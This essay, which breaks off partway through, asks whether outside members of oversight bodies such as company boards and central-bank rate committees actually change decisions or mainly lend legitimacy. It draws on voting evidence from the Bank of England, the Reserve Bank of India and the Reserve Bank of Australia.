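# Do external members of internal oversight bodies change decisions or only legitimize them?

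## What would it mean for an outside member to change a decision?

An internal oversight body is a board or committee within an organisation that approves, checks or advises on that organisation's own decisions. The law requires some of these bodies, such as the board of directors a company must have to incorporate, while managers chose to set up others. Many include outside members. Central banks put academic economists on the committees that set interest rates, companies appoint directors who have never worked for them, universities add lay people to the boards that review research on human subjects, and nuclear operators bring in outside engineers to check safety.

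*What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010) points out that the official reasons for appointing outsiders are similar across fields. The Bank of England, the US Food and Drug Administration and advocates of outside company directors all appeal to knowledge or perspective that insiders lack. Sceptics reply that a respectable outsider mostly makes a decision look scrutinised. Both accounts could be true of the same committee, so it helps to define each claim exactly.

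### Who counts as an outsider

An external member, or outsider, is someone the organisation does not employ and whose career does not depend on its management. An internal member, or insider, is an executive or employee. A mixed committee has both. The definition of an outsider includes career independence because a consultant who relies on the organisation's contracts for income is not on its payroll, but may still be unable to risk a quarrel with its chief executive.

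Regulators turn this idea into checklists. The European Union's securities and banking regulators, ESMA and EBA (2026), published draft guidelines on who may sit on the boards of banks and investment firms. A board member counts as "being independent" if no present or recent link to the firm or its management could sway the member's judgement. The regulators would presume that a member is not independent if that person was an executive in the group within the past five years, represents a controlling shareholder, was a principal of the firm's auditor within the past three years, is a close relative of an executive, or has sat on the board for twelve consecutive years. A firm can rebut the presumption by explaining to its supervisor why the tie does not matter.

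ESMA and EBA distinguish this from "independence of mind", which they expect of every board member, including executives. Independence of mind is a pattern of behaviour: challenging colleagues' proposals, questioning the executives and resisting groupthink. Firms are supposed to judge it by how the person has behaved. The draft states that a member can pass the test of ties without showing this behaviour. ESMA and EBA's *Final report on guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2018) already had a section on how the two notions interact.

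Legal scholars have worried about the gap too. *Setting the Record Straight* (Clarke, 2006) distinguishes three concepts covered by the phrase "independent director". A 2024 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs argues that defining independence as a lack of ties to management draws attention away from independent thought. On that view, directors today have to guard against overzealous managers at least as much as idle ones, and a director with no ties to the chief executive may still share all of his enthusiasms.

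Statistical studies usually measure formal independence, because public filings record a member's ties but mostly don't show how the member thinks. If such a study finds no effect, outsiders may be powerless, or the members it counted as independent may not think independently.

### What counts as a change

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as follows: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over traffic if they would have done so anyway, whereas a policeman who turns aside cars that would have gone straight ahead does. In many committee approvals, the outside members likewise agree to something management was going to do anyway.

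Dahl wrote the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, then M is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and A has no power over that response. M is negative when A's action makes the response less likely, as in Dahl's example of a father whose request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead.

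An outside committee member's effect should be measured on the organisation's final decision, including its terms and timing. The natural comparison is the same committee with an insider in the outsider's seat, because comparing with an empty seat would credit the outsider with everything that any competent extra person would have spotted. Researchers can often use records to estimate the probability of a given decision with the outsider (p₁). The probability with an insider instead (p₂) is harder to estimate because that committee never existed and can't be observed.

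### Four routes of influence

Outside members can change a decision by voting, by what they say in meetings, by what management expects them to say, and by alerting people outside the body.

The vote is the easiest to analyse because it is arithmetic. A vote is decisive if the committee's decision would have been different without it. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee has five insiders and four outsiders, so a majority is five votes. If the outsiders vote together, they need only one insider to join them, so they can overturn any insider majority that isn't unanimous. They win 5–4 if one insider joins them and 6–3 if two do.

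On a committee of seven insiders and two outsiders, the outsiders can reverse the result only when the insiders split 4–3. If the insiders split 5–2, the outsiders can join the minority and still lose 5–4. More generally, on a committee with an odd number of members, n, united outsiders can defeat an insider position whenever fewer than (n + 1)/2 insiders hold it.

| Insiders | Outsiders | Insider splits in which united outsiders decide the result |
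|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4–4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4–3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3–3, 4–2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3–2, 4–1 |
| 4 | 5 | every split, and 4–0 |

Suppose a nine-member body decides by majority vote, its chair is an insider, and each other insider sides with the chair nine times in ten, independently of the rest. Four outsiders voting together can defeat the chair if at least one of the five insiders breaks with the chair, which happens in about 34% of votes. Two outsiders would need three of the seven insiders to join them, and the insiders split 4–3 in fewer than 2% of votes. Real insiders confer beforehand, so the true figures will differ, but outsiders' chances of changing a decision drop quickly as their number falls.

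All of this assumes that the outsiders agree with each other. If four of them split 2–2, their votes cancel out. A lone outsider on a committee of nine can decide a vote only when the other eight are tied, yet rules such as ESMA and EBA's draft require, as a general principle, just one independent member at smaller unlisted firms. An advisory body can make recommendations, but the organisation does not need its consent, so any influence outsiders have there must come from something other than their votes.

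One way an outside member can change a decision is through argument. The member asks a question or supplies a fact, some insiders change their minds, and the committee votes unanimously for something it would not otherwise have chosen. This depends heavily on information rights, meaning the right to access documents, staff and data without management choosing what to show, because a member who sees only the meeting slides can question only what is in them.

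Anticipatory influence happens earlier, when management expects the committee to object and changes the proposal beforehand. Political scientists, following Carl Friedrich, call this "anticipated reactions". The Bank of England has a small, formal version of it. Hansen and McMahon describe how the Governor ends each meeting by proposing the interest rate that he believes will command a majority. If a governor wants a half-point cut but expects most members to oppose it, he might propose a quarter point instead. The minutes would then show him on the winning side, even though the committee had changed his proposal. Managers have little reason to change a proposal for a committee that cannot outvote, persuade or embarrass them.

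The fourth route, the alarm, works through embarrassment. An outsider who has lost the argument inside can warn regulators, investors, staff or the press by dissenting publicly or resigning. Hansen and McMahon cite evidence that financial markets react to dissenting votes on the Bank's committee by adjusting the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on loans of different lengths. A member can therefore lose the vote and still affect the economy. But the alarm works only if people outside learn of the dissent, and while the Bank publishes its members' votes, company boards typically keep theirs secret. A comply-or-explain rule creates a milder, routine alarm by requiring management to give its reasons to a regulator or the public whenever it rejects advice. Resignation draws more attention, but a member can use it only once and then loses the other three routes.

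### Outsiders as ceremony

The classic statement of the sceptical view is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures of doubtful effect on the work because society treats certain structures as the mark of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts these structures gains support and becomes more likely to survive, whether or not they make it better at its job. Having the right structure, they wrote, "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned."

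One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the econometric forecast. Possibly nobody reads, understands or believes it, but it still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can point to it as proof that they followed a prudent procedure. They make a similar point about highly professional consultants, who may be hard to justify by productivity but bring "external blessings". The argument extends easily to an eminent scientist on a safety committee, although Meyer and Rowan were not writing about outside committee members.

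Meyer and Rowan also explained that an empty structure survives because the organisation keeps it separate from the real work, which they called decoupling. Goals become vague, performance data drop out of view, and inspection becomes a ritual. Hospitals, in their account, try to ignore information on cure rates. The people who ought to inspect the work often cooperate, including boards of trustees and accrediting agencies that accept credentials and vague goals at face value. A decoupled oversight committee would meet on schedule, receive a summary, and approve it without ever seeing the underlying figures.

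Legitimation here means a gain in trust or acceptance that comes from the outsiders' presence rather than from any change they made to decisions. Whether outsiders do win trust for organisations that ignore them is a separate empirical question.

Legitimation and influence are rivals to some extent, since a committee whose outsiders have M equal to zero can only legitimate. But the theory does not rule out that a structure adopted for appearances can also affect decisions. Meyer and Rowan held that all organisations face both practical and ceremonial demands, in different proportions. They wrote that the confidence that ceremony produces "is in no way fraudulent", because people who have committed themselves to the façade also work backstage to make things come out right.

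Once management relies on an outside member's good name, that member can threaten to withdraw it by resigning. The threat carries weight only if the member's presence was valuable to the company, so an outsider's power to raise the alarm depends on the legitimacy they lend. A company that recruits a famous critic for show may therefore give the critic some leverage, though the critic may never use it.

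### Why the record is hard to read

Ten years of minutes without a single dissent are not enough to tell whether outside members influenced decisions. Management may have learned what the outsiders would accept and never proposed anything else, or the outsiders may have accepted whatever it proposed.

Weingast and Moran faced this problem in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, their 1982 study of the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices. Critics had cited rare and superficial oversight hearings as proof that Congress did not control agencies. Weingast and Moran answered that hearings would also be rare if Congress had firm control, because it would hardly ever need to use "the club behind the door" if budgets and appointments kept an agency in line. The number of hearings therefore could not show whether Congress was in control.

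Using data for 1964 to 1976, they compared the commission's choice of cases with the voting records of the senators on its oversight subcommittee, as scored by a liberal pressure group. When the subcommittee favoured consumer activism more strongly, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer protection law. The 1976 election removed most of the subcommittee's members. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate publicly turned against the agency, which its own members had encouraged for a decade. Other scholars later disputed this reading of the commission, and a shift in public mood could have influenced both senators and regulators. The logic of the test is still sound, because if overseers matter, changing them should change the behaviour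 of the people they oversee.

Dissents can mislead in the opposite direction, because a member who dissents has lost the vote. Outside members who dissent every month may be failing to change the committee's decisions.

Being on the winning side is also weak evidence that a member changed the decision. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by influence, using the link between each senator's vote and the fate of the bill. Dahl called the flaw in this method the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way would top the ranking while influencing nobody. Solving this problem requires a record of who held which position before the vote, and Dahl doubted that many such records existed even for the Senate. They are harder still to get for company boards, where the votes themselves are usually secret.

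Participants give conflicting answers when asked whether outside members change decisions. A member of the panel that reviewed Australia's central bank in 2022 and 2023 wrote in The Conversation that one former governor, Ian Macfarlane, thought the bank's nine-member board had traditionally behaved more like an advisory committee, leaving control with the insiders. Another former governor, Philip Lowe, insisted that all nine members made the decisions together. The panel consulted 27 current or past board members and heard both views.

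Selection is another problem, because organisations do not appoint outsiders at random. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, concluded from the research on companies that boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power, company performance, and changes of ownership or chief executive. If firms in trouble add outsiders to calm investors, outsiders will appear to cause trouble. If cautious firms like to appoint them, outsiders will appear to cause caution. If powerful chief executives choose agreeable ones, outsiders will appear to do nothing, a finding that is true of those outsiders but no guide to others. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, suggested reading many board studies as joint statements about how firms select directors and what the directors then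 do. A plain correlation between outsiders and good conduct is therefore weak evidence that the outsiders caused it.

### What each hypothesis predicts

We can distinguish the competing accounts by looking at more than the final vote. The table separates open influence through votes and argument, influence through anticipation, and pure legitimation.

| Evidence | Open influence | Anticipatory influence | Legitimation only |
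|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents | Some, mostly on contested matters; outsiders sometimes win | Few | Few, or frequent and without consequence |
| Amended proposals | The committee amends or returns proposals | Management alters drafts before the meeting | Little change at either stage |
| Information requests | Frequent, and management answers them | Enough to convince management that outsiders would notice a problem | Few, or management ignores them |
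| After a rule gives outsiders more votes, access or publicity | Decisions shift | Proposals shift, even if dissents stay rare | Procedures and public statements change; decisions do not |

Dissents are the easiest of these to count and probably the least informative. Amendments are more informative, but only to someone who can compare early drafts with the version that reached the committee, and few organisations release early drafts. The prediction about information requests follows from Meyer and Rowan's proposition that organisations that depend on ceremony try to minimise inspection. It helps distinguish a committee with anticipatory influence from one that only legitimizes decisions. Both may approve everything, but only the first gives management a reason to fear what its members might find.

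A change in the rules is the best test available, especially when a legislature or regulator imposes it on many organisations at once rather than letting each choose for itself. The test is still imperfect, because new rules tend to follow a scandal or crisis, when managers might have acted differently anyway, and often come with other reforms. The size of the change also matters. If a rule raises the number of outsiders on a nine-member committee from one to two, they have the deciding votes only when the seven insiders split 4–3. Finding no shift in votes after such a rule would be very weak evidence about what four outsiders could do.

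## Do outsiders on interest-rate committees vote differently, and does it matter?

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets Britain's official interest rate, is an unusually good place to study outsiders' influence, because every member has one vote and the Bank publishes each vote by name. The committee first met in June 1997. Its five insiders are Bank executives, including the Governor, who chairs the committee. The four outsiders mostly work part-time and have no management duties. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints them to renewable three-year terms. The Bank's management therefore can't choose the outsiders, though a Chancellor who wants lower interest rates can try to appoint people who will vote for them.

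Outsiders on the MPC also have good access to information. They get every staff briefing on monetary policy, attend the meetings in full and have their own economists to do research. Hansen and McMahon (2008), in *Delayed Doves*, describe the committee's routine in its first decade. Members spent half a day with Bank staff on the Friday before a decision, debated the following Wednesday, and on the Thursday told each other how they were inclined to vote. The deputy governor for monetary policy spoke first and the Governor last. The Bank published the votes two weeks later. According to the exchange operator CME Group, the Bank has released the votes with the decision since August 2015, and the committee has met eight times a year instead of monthly since 2016.

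### Who dissents, and in which direction

Outsiders dissent much more often than insiders. Spencer's *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members* covers 642 votes from July 1997 to June 2003. Outsiders opposed the majority in 77 of their 286 votes (27%), and insiders in 29 of their 356 (8%). Three quarters of the outsiders' dissents were for a lower rate than the majority chose, while 86% of the insiders' were for a higher one.

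Eddie George, the Governor at the time, accounts for a little of the gap. He voted 74 times and was never in the minority. Hansen and McMahon doubt that his votes always reflected his own view, because he proposed a rate that he expected to pass. If so, he would resemble Dahl's chameleon. Leaving him out raises the insiders' dissent rate only to 10%.

Outsiders differed widely among themselves, though. Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, extended the count to May 2007, covering 121 meetings and 1,057 votes. Outsiders had dissented 102 times and insiders 51. But four outsiders (DeAnne Julius, Sushil Wadhwani, Stephen Nickell and Christopher Allsopp) cast 51 of the 73 outsider dissents for lower rates, and six of the fourteen outsiders dissented more often for higher rates than for lower ones. In Harris and Spencer's model of the decision to dissent, a member's career history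 made almost no difference, while the inflation forecast and fixed differences between individuals mattered a great deal. They concluded that explaining votes mainly by insider or outsider status is "overly simplistic".

Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes (2013), in *Inferring Hawks and Doves from Voting Records*, reached a compatible result with a method that political scientists use on legislators. They gave each member a position x on a line from dove to hawk and set the probability of a vote for the higher of two rates at

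P = logit⁻¹(βx − α)

Here logit⁻¹ is a function that converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. α is large at meetings where conditions favour the lower rate, and β measures how strongly hawkishness determined the votes at that meeting. Insiders clustered near the middle of the line, while outsiders held most of the positions at both extremes. Neither group was more hawkish overall. On this evidence, adding outsiders widens the range of opinion on the committee without consistently pushing it in either direction.

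It also matters which outsiders the government picks. Spencer gives the example of Charles Goodhart, an outsider who dissented three times, always for higher rates. In 2000 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, replaced him with Allsopp, who dissented eleven times, always for lower rates. *From doves to hawks* (Hix, Hoyland and Vivyan, 2007) compared departing members with their successors over the decade and found that the committee's changing composition complemented the government's fiscal policy. Any estimate of how outsiders vote therefore partly reflects whom one Chancellor chose to appoint.

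### The quiet first year

Members who served at different times faced different economies, so raw dissent rates can mislead. Hansen and McMahon therefore compared members at the same meeting. They regressed the votes of 25 members from July 1997 to August 2007 on whether the member was an insider, with a separate constant for each month. Insiders voted for rates 3.5 basis points higher on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Adjusting for age, education and previous career reduced the gap to 2.8 basis points. Members vote in steps of 25 basis points, so the adjusted gap implies that replacing an outsider with an insider would change that one vote at about 11% of meetings.

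In their first twelve months, outsiders voted like insiders. After that they voted for rates about 6 basis points lower, while insiders did not change with experience. That gap is equivalent to an experienced outsider voting one step lower than an insider at roughly a quarter of meetings. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Hansen and McMahon compared members' votes with their own earlier votes, so it is not solely due to members who favor lower rates staying longer.

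Hansen and McMahon show that, in a simple model, learning on the job does not explain why members would take a year to start disagreeing. If two members pursue the same inflation target, share their information, update their beliefs rationally and agree at the start, more evidence should not make them disagree. Hansen and McMahon infer that at least one of the two groups was not voting as the government intended, though they can't tell from the votes which one.

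Hansen and McMahon also looked for career motives. From February 2000 to February 2003, outsiders had good reason to think that reappointment was impossible, because the Chancellor had reappointed none of the first group. Over time, outsiders' votes moved away from insiders' by similar amounts whether or not the outsiders could hope for a second term. Academics, who often have secure jobs to return to, behaved no differently from non-academics. Career motives therefore look like a weak explanation for the outsiders' behaviour, at least in this period. Newcomers may hold back their own views until they have settled in, but Hansen and McMahon had no direct test of that.

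*The dynamic voting patterns of the Bank of England's MPC* (Berk, 2011) used votes from 1997 to 2008 and found that insiders and outsiders diverged even later, only in the third and final year of the outsiders' term. It suggested longer terms or more frequent reappointment. Depending on which estimate is right, an outsider on a three-year term votes much like an insider for the first one to two years.

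Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, found that members voted differently from one another, but not according to whether they were insiders or outsiders. They used 971 votes by 19 members to estimate how each member's vote responded to the Bank's forecasts of inflation and output. (Besley was an outsider on the committee at the time.) This conflicts with *Delayed Doves* less than it seems to, because two members can respond equally strongly to a worsening forecast while one of them always prefers a slightly lower rate. The paper did test for a constant difference of that kind, but its estimates of members' preferred long-run rates ranged over several percentage points, so a gap of a few hundredths of a point would be hard to detect.

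### Do outsiders know less, or want something different?

Outsiders might vote differently because they have different preferences or different information. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014) tried to separate these two explanations using 142 meetings from June 1997 to March 2009, in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*

In their model, the committee chooses between two interest rates without knowing which one the economy needs. Before the vote, members share a belief q, the probability that the higher rate is right, based on the published data, the staff forecast and whatever colleagues have said. Each member also has a private impression, s, which centres on 1 if the higher rate is right and on 0 if the lower one is, with a random error of typical size σ. Better-informed members have a smaller σ. Finally, each member has a bias, θ. Members with θ above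 0.5 consider it worse to set the rate too low by mistake than too high, and those with θ below 0.5 think the opposite.

A member votes for the higher rate when s is at least as large as a cutoff:

s* = ½ − σ² [ln(θ/(1−θ)) + ln(q/(1−q))]

A hawk has a lower cutoff for voting for the higher rate, and every member's cutoff falls when the shared evidence already favours that rate. Poorly informed members give more weight to bias and shared evidence because σ², which is larger for them, multiplies both.

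Preferences and information affect votes differently. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often whatever the economy needs, while a well-informed member votes for it more often when the economy needs it and less often when it does not. Nobody can observe what the economy needed, so Hansen and colleagues estimated it from the votes and from expectations before each meeting, taken chiefly from a Reuters survey of 30 to 50 economists.

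The first two rows below are their estimates. The other two follow from the formula when the shared evidence is evenly balanced (q = 0.5).

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Error in private impression, σ | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Bias, θ | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Cutoff for the higher rate, s* | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Chance that one member, voting alone, is right | 89% | 81% |

Hansen and colleagues then simulated whole committees. Five insiders were right about nine percentage points more often than one insider, but nine insiders were only one to three points better than five. Nine outsiders were right 95% of the time. The researchers also tested the economist Alan Blinder's argument that dovish outsiders improve decisions by moderating hawkish insiders. When the shared evidence favoured the higher rate (q = 0.75), a large committee of outsiders did as well as one of insiders, because the insiders were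 too slow to act on signs that the lower rate was right. When the evidence favoured the lower rate (q = 0.25), the insiders' advantage grew, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Hansen and colleagues concluded that a small committee of well-informed insiders would do very well, and that the case for outsiders "needs more careful thinking".

Each of those simulated committees contained only one type of member, but the real MPC is mixed. With the same estimates and q = 0.5 again, the formula gives a committee of five insiders and four outsiders about a 99.6% chance of making the right decision, compared with 98.6% for the five insiders alone and 99.7% for nine insiders. The outsiders' votes would reverse the insiders' majority at one or two meetings in a hundred. So in the model, adding four outsiders improves decisions slightly, by about as much as adding four more insiders would.

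How much to trust this finding depends on the model's assumptions. The one that most worries critics of the Bank is that members' errors are unrelated to each other, given the true state of the economy. If five insiders trust the same staff forecast and it is wrong, they will tend to agree, and the model can overrate their accuracy because they agree. Wadhwani complained in 2002 that inflation had always come in below the committee's two-year forecast, and Spencer suggests that insiders may have had more faith than outsiders in the Bank's in-house models. If an outsider rightly voted for lower rates because the forecast was too high, the model could still rate that member as badly informed.

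The estimates of bias are also sensitive to the assumption that members vote as if their own vote settled the matter. If members instead consider only the case in which their colleagues are tied, the estimated bias is almost the same for insiders (0.54) and outsiders (0.51). The first assumption predicts votes slightly better, by one to three percentage points. The gap in information is the same under both assumptions.

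The biggest omission is persuasion. Anything an outsider says that convinces the others becomes part of q, the common belief, and isn't credited to the outsider. Because σ measures only the differences that remain between members' views after discussion, an outsider who won over the whole committee would look no better informed than one who had kept quiet. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure such effects. If such effects exist, the simulations show what happens when some members lose their votes but still take part in the discussion, as on an advisory body. Even then, the data give a reason to let outsiders vote, because members' private assessments still differed after long discussion and voting brought those remaining differences into the decision.

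Part of the outsiders' information gap may come from the job itself, and full access to briefings does not make up for this. Hansen and colleagues point out that outsiders work part-time, have less control over what the staff study and see less of the Bank's other business.

### When did outsiders change the rate?

Outsiders overturn the insiders' view only when at least three of the five insiders are on the losing side. This happened in August 2005, when Mervyn King, Governor from 2003 to 2013, suffered his first defeat. He and three other insiders, deputy governors Rachel Lomax and Andrew Large and executive director Paul Tucker, opposed a quarter-point cut to 4.5%, according to RTÉ's *BoE chief opposed British rates cut*. The four outsiders and the Bank's chief economist, Charles Bean, outvoted them, as Central Banking's *King sees no bloc vote on MPC* reported. The insiders alone would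 have left the rate unchanged by four votes to one.

His next three defeats were different, with two outsiders on his side each time. In June 2007 King wanted a rate rise, and one insider and two outsiders voted with him, according to The Irish Times. In August 2009 he wanted the Bank to buy more bonds to stimulate the economy, and only two outsiders, Tim Besley and David Miles, agreed, Professional Adviser reported. In June 2012 he again wanted more bond purchases. domain-b's *Bank of England votes 5-4 against more stimulus* (2012) lists his allies as the outsiders Miles and Adam Posen and one insider, Paul Fisher. The table adds two close votes from 2025.

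| Meeting | Winning option | Insiders for–against | Outsiders for–against | Insiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Cut to 4.5% | 1–4 | 4–0 | **No cut** |
| June 2007 | Hold at 5.5% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Same |
| August 2009 | £50bn of bonds, not £75bn | 4–1 | 2–2 | Same |
| June 2012 | No further bond purchases | 3–2 | 2–2 | Same |
| August 2025 | Cut to 4% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Same |
| November 2025 | Hold at 4% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Same |

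The outsiders split evenly in five of the six votes, as one might expect of a group with members at both ends of the range. In the sixth, all four voted together and reversed the insiders' decision. There may have been other reversals in the committee's history, since a Governor can also win with one other insider and three outsiders against the remaining three insiders.

The table bears on a 2009 dispute between King and David Blanchflower, who had recently left the committee. Blanchflower accused King of ruling the Bank with an "iron fist" and crushing dissent. *King hits back at Blanchflower* (Eaton, 2009) reports that King told a parliamentary committee to look at the voting record, because he had been outvoted three times. But in two of those three defeats, most of the Bank's other executives also voted against him. The defeats are therefore good evidence that his subordinates could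 defy him, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could prevail over the Bank.

The one clear reversal, the 2005 cut, did not necessarily improve policy either. Evan Davis, writing for the BBC (2007), said it was in retrospect probably the worst decision the Bank had taken. Bank officials nonetheless believed that the Governor's defeat had "enhanced the Committee's credibility", according to Central Banking's *Bank of England governor may be outvoted on rates*. If they were right, the committee gained trust because outsiders had visibly changed a decision.

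In August 2025 an outsider cast the deciding vote for a rate cut, but most insiders also supported it, so the outsiders as a group did not change the result. In the first round, Governor Andrew Bailey, deputy governors Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden, and the outsider Swati Dhingra voted for a quarter-point cut from 4.25%. Deputy governor Clare Lombardelli, chief economist Huw Pill, and the outsiders Megan Greene and Catherine Mann voted for no change. The fourth outsider, Alan Taylor, wanted a half-point cut. No option had five votes, so the committee voted again, Taylor settled for a quarter point, and the cut passed 5–4.

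If Taylor had switched to no change, the rate would have stayed at 4.25%, but that was unlikely because he wanted a larger cut. If he had refused to choose, the Governor's casting vote would presumably have broken the 4–4 tie in favour of the cut. The insiders alone favoured it three to two. In November the committee voted 5–4 against a cut. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* lists all nine votes, and only the Governor had changed sides since August.

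### The return of dissent

When Kristin Forbes left her outside seat in 2017, she warned that dissent was disappearing. By her count, as summarised in the New Statesman, about 10% of votes went against the majority in the committee's first 16 years, and insiders cast a third of those dissents. From 2014 the share of dissenting votes fell to 3%, and no insider had dissented since 2013.

Insiders began to dissent again that November, when deputy governors Jon Cunliffe and Dave Ramsden opposed a rate rise, but they still did so rarely for some years. Moneyfacts (2025), a financial information company, quotes a count of five dissents in 100 insider votes starting in November 2021, which would cover 20 meetings.

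Dissent has been far more common since the summer of 2025 than in the period Forbes described. The committee split 5–4 in August and 7–2 in September, then 5–4 at three meetings in a row, in November, December (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025*, 2025) and February (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026*, 2026). Later in 2026 it voted 7–2 in June (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026), 6–3 in July (Bank of England, July minutes) and 8–1 in November. These eight meetings produced 24 dissents in 72 votes, or one in three. The share would still be about a quarter if the other three meetings in the period had all been unanimous. Insiders cast two of the four dissents in both August and November 2025.

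Tony Yates, a former head of monetary policy strategy at the Bank, told the New Statesman that insiders "act like a block vote" and should lose their majority. King had said in 2005 that voting as a group would be "a very bad idea". Insiders did vote as Yates describes from 2014 to 2017, but not in the close votes of 2025, so an outsider's chance of affecting the result has depended heavily on whether the insiders were divided. Yates also wants to bar outsiders from taking jobs at the Bank afterwards, arguing that the prospect of a well-paid post gives them a reason to behave. Ben Broadbent, for example, moved from an outside seat to a deputy governorship in 2014.

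More dissent does not necessarily mean more influence. In 2026 two members voted for a rise in June and three in July. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that all nine wanted a rise in November, and eight backed the quarter-point increase to 4%. The early dissenters may have persuaded their colleagues, but energy costs were also pushing inflation up, which gave everyone a new reason to support a rise. The only dissenter in November was again an outsider, Mann, who wanted a bigger rise, to 4.25% (Financial News, *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%*, 2026).

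### India's even split

Since 2016, three officials of the Reserve Bank of India and three outsiders appointed by the government have set the country's interest rate. The Governor has a casting vote in a tie, so the three outsiders need one insider to join them to overrule the Governor, as London's four do. But India has only two insiders besides the Governor who might join them, while London has four. On the earlier assumption that each sides with the chair nine times in ten, at least one would vote against the chair in 19% of votes in India, compared with 34% in London. Outsiders can therefore have a larger share of the seats but less power to overrule the chair.

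Indian outsiders have other advantages. They serve a single four-year term, which gives them an extra year to learn the job and no prospect of reappointment. Each member also publishes a signed explanation of their vote, which the Bank of England's MPC began doing only in November 2025. But the outsiders still have to agree with each other. In August 2024 Ashima Goyal and Jayanth Varma voted for a cut, the third outsider, Shashanka Bhide, sided with the insiders, and the committee held the rate by four votes to two.

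## What happened when Australia gave outsiders a majority and published the votes?

Outsiders have a larger share of the votes in Australia than in Britain or India. They hold six of the nine seats on the board that sets interest rates, so any five of them can overrule everyone else. They also held six seats before the 2025 reforms, which were meant to change their expertise, their access to information and what the public learned about the votes. Because their voting power stayed the same, Australia is a useful before-and-after case.

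### A majority that never overruled management

The old Reserve Bank Board consisted of the Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), who chaired it, the Deputy Governor, the Treasury Secretary and six outsiders appointed by the Treasurer, Australia's finance minister. The Treasury Secretary, the finance ministry's most senior civil servant, didn't work for the Bank either, but sat on the board by right of office and could draw on the Treasury's staff and forecasts. Australians therefore usually count only the six appointed members as external. The other three are called "officials" here.

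The board could decide by majority vote, but it usually reached what its members regarded as broad agreement, and it did not record individual votes. The Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia reported in *An RBA fit for the future* (2023) that the board had not voted against a recommendation from the Bank's executives in at least a decade.

Executives might have recommended only what they knew the board would accept. The three-member review panel based its criticism on other evidence, about the outsiders' expertise, the information they had and how they saw their role.

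The panel found the outsiders had less economic expertise than their counterparts in Britain, the United States, Norway and New Zealand. Current and former members variously described the board's job as giving real-time feedback on the economy, offering an informed second opinion, or applying a "pub test" of how the public might understand a decision. The panel thought that, as a result, the economic judgements behind each recommendation received too little outside challenge. Some people it consulted disagreed and valued business leaders' experience of making decisions under uncertainty.

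The outsiders also had little time to prepare. Staff and executives spent about two weeks preparing the analysis and, usually, a recommendation. The outsiders got the papers on a Friday and met the following Tuesday for a little under four hours. They spent a day or two a month on the job, compared with about three days a week for outsiders at the Bank of England. They mostly had no access to staff below the rank of Assistant Governor and did not attend the Bank's internal policy discussions. From 2016 to 2019, when inflation was below target, the board's papers generally did not set out alternatives to the recommended policy.

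The most damaging examples come from the pandemic. In 2020 the Bank adopted a yield target, a commitment to keep the interest rate on certain government bonds near a set level. According to the panel, executives did not consult the board about extending the target that September or about ceasing to defend it in October 2021. Nor did the board learn that senior staff had discussed dropping the target in mid-2021. In October 2020 the Governor, Philip Lowe, began telling the public how long rates were likely to stay low, but the preceding board papers had not presented this as a policy decision. Executives may still have considered how the board would react, but they evidently weren't worried enough to consult it first.

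The outsiders were partly responsible for how little they knew. When the board approved a large bond-buying programme in November 2020, it had neither received nor asked for a detailed enough analysis of the costs and financial risks. The panel accepted that the Bank had to act fast in March 2020, but thought this was less of an excuse by November.

### The Governor's reply

Lowe rejected this description of the board. "The review panel did not sit in the boardroom," he told reporters (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2023, *Lowe rebuts panel's 'meek' portrayal of board, addresses his future*). He said members probed and challenged him, and that he sometimes spoke last.

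Lowe's account is consistent with the unbroken record if, like the Bank of England's Governor, he proposed what he expected to pass. It is harder to reconcile with the practice of sending out a written recommendation days before the meeting, although members could have talked him out of some of those recommendations. Lively discussion in the boardroom would not resolve the panel's complaint about decisions that never came before the board.

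Lowe also doubted that a different structure would have led to fundamentally different outcomes, because central banks around the world were facing the same problems. The panel had noted that many other central banks were slow to respond to rising inflation in 2022. Lowe did expect some benefit from the reforms, but he thought it would come from board members spending more time with the Bank's staff, not from having two boards or changing the members.

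### What changed in 2025

The new Monetary Policy Board has nine seats, like the old one, and the Governor still chairs it. Two experts the panel commissioned wanted an outsider as chair, because chairs set agendas and shape discussion. The panel disagreed, partly because the Governor would have to explain the decisions in public. It recommended that outsiders spend about a day a week on the job, have direct access to staff, and get a small secretariat that reports to them.

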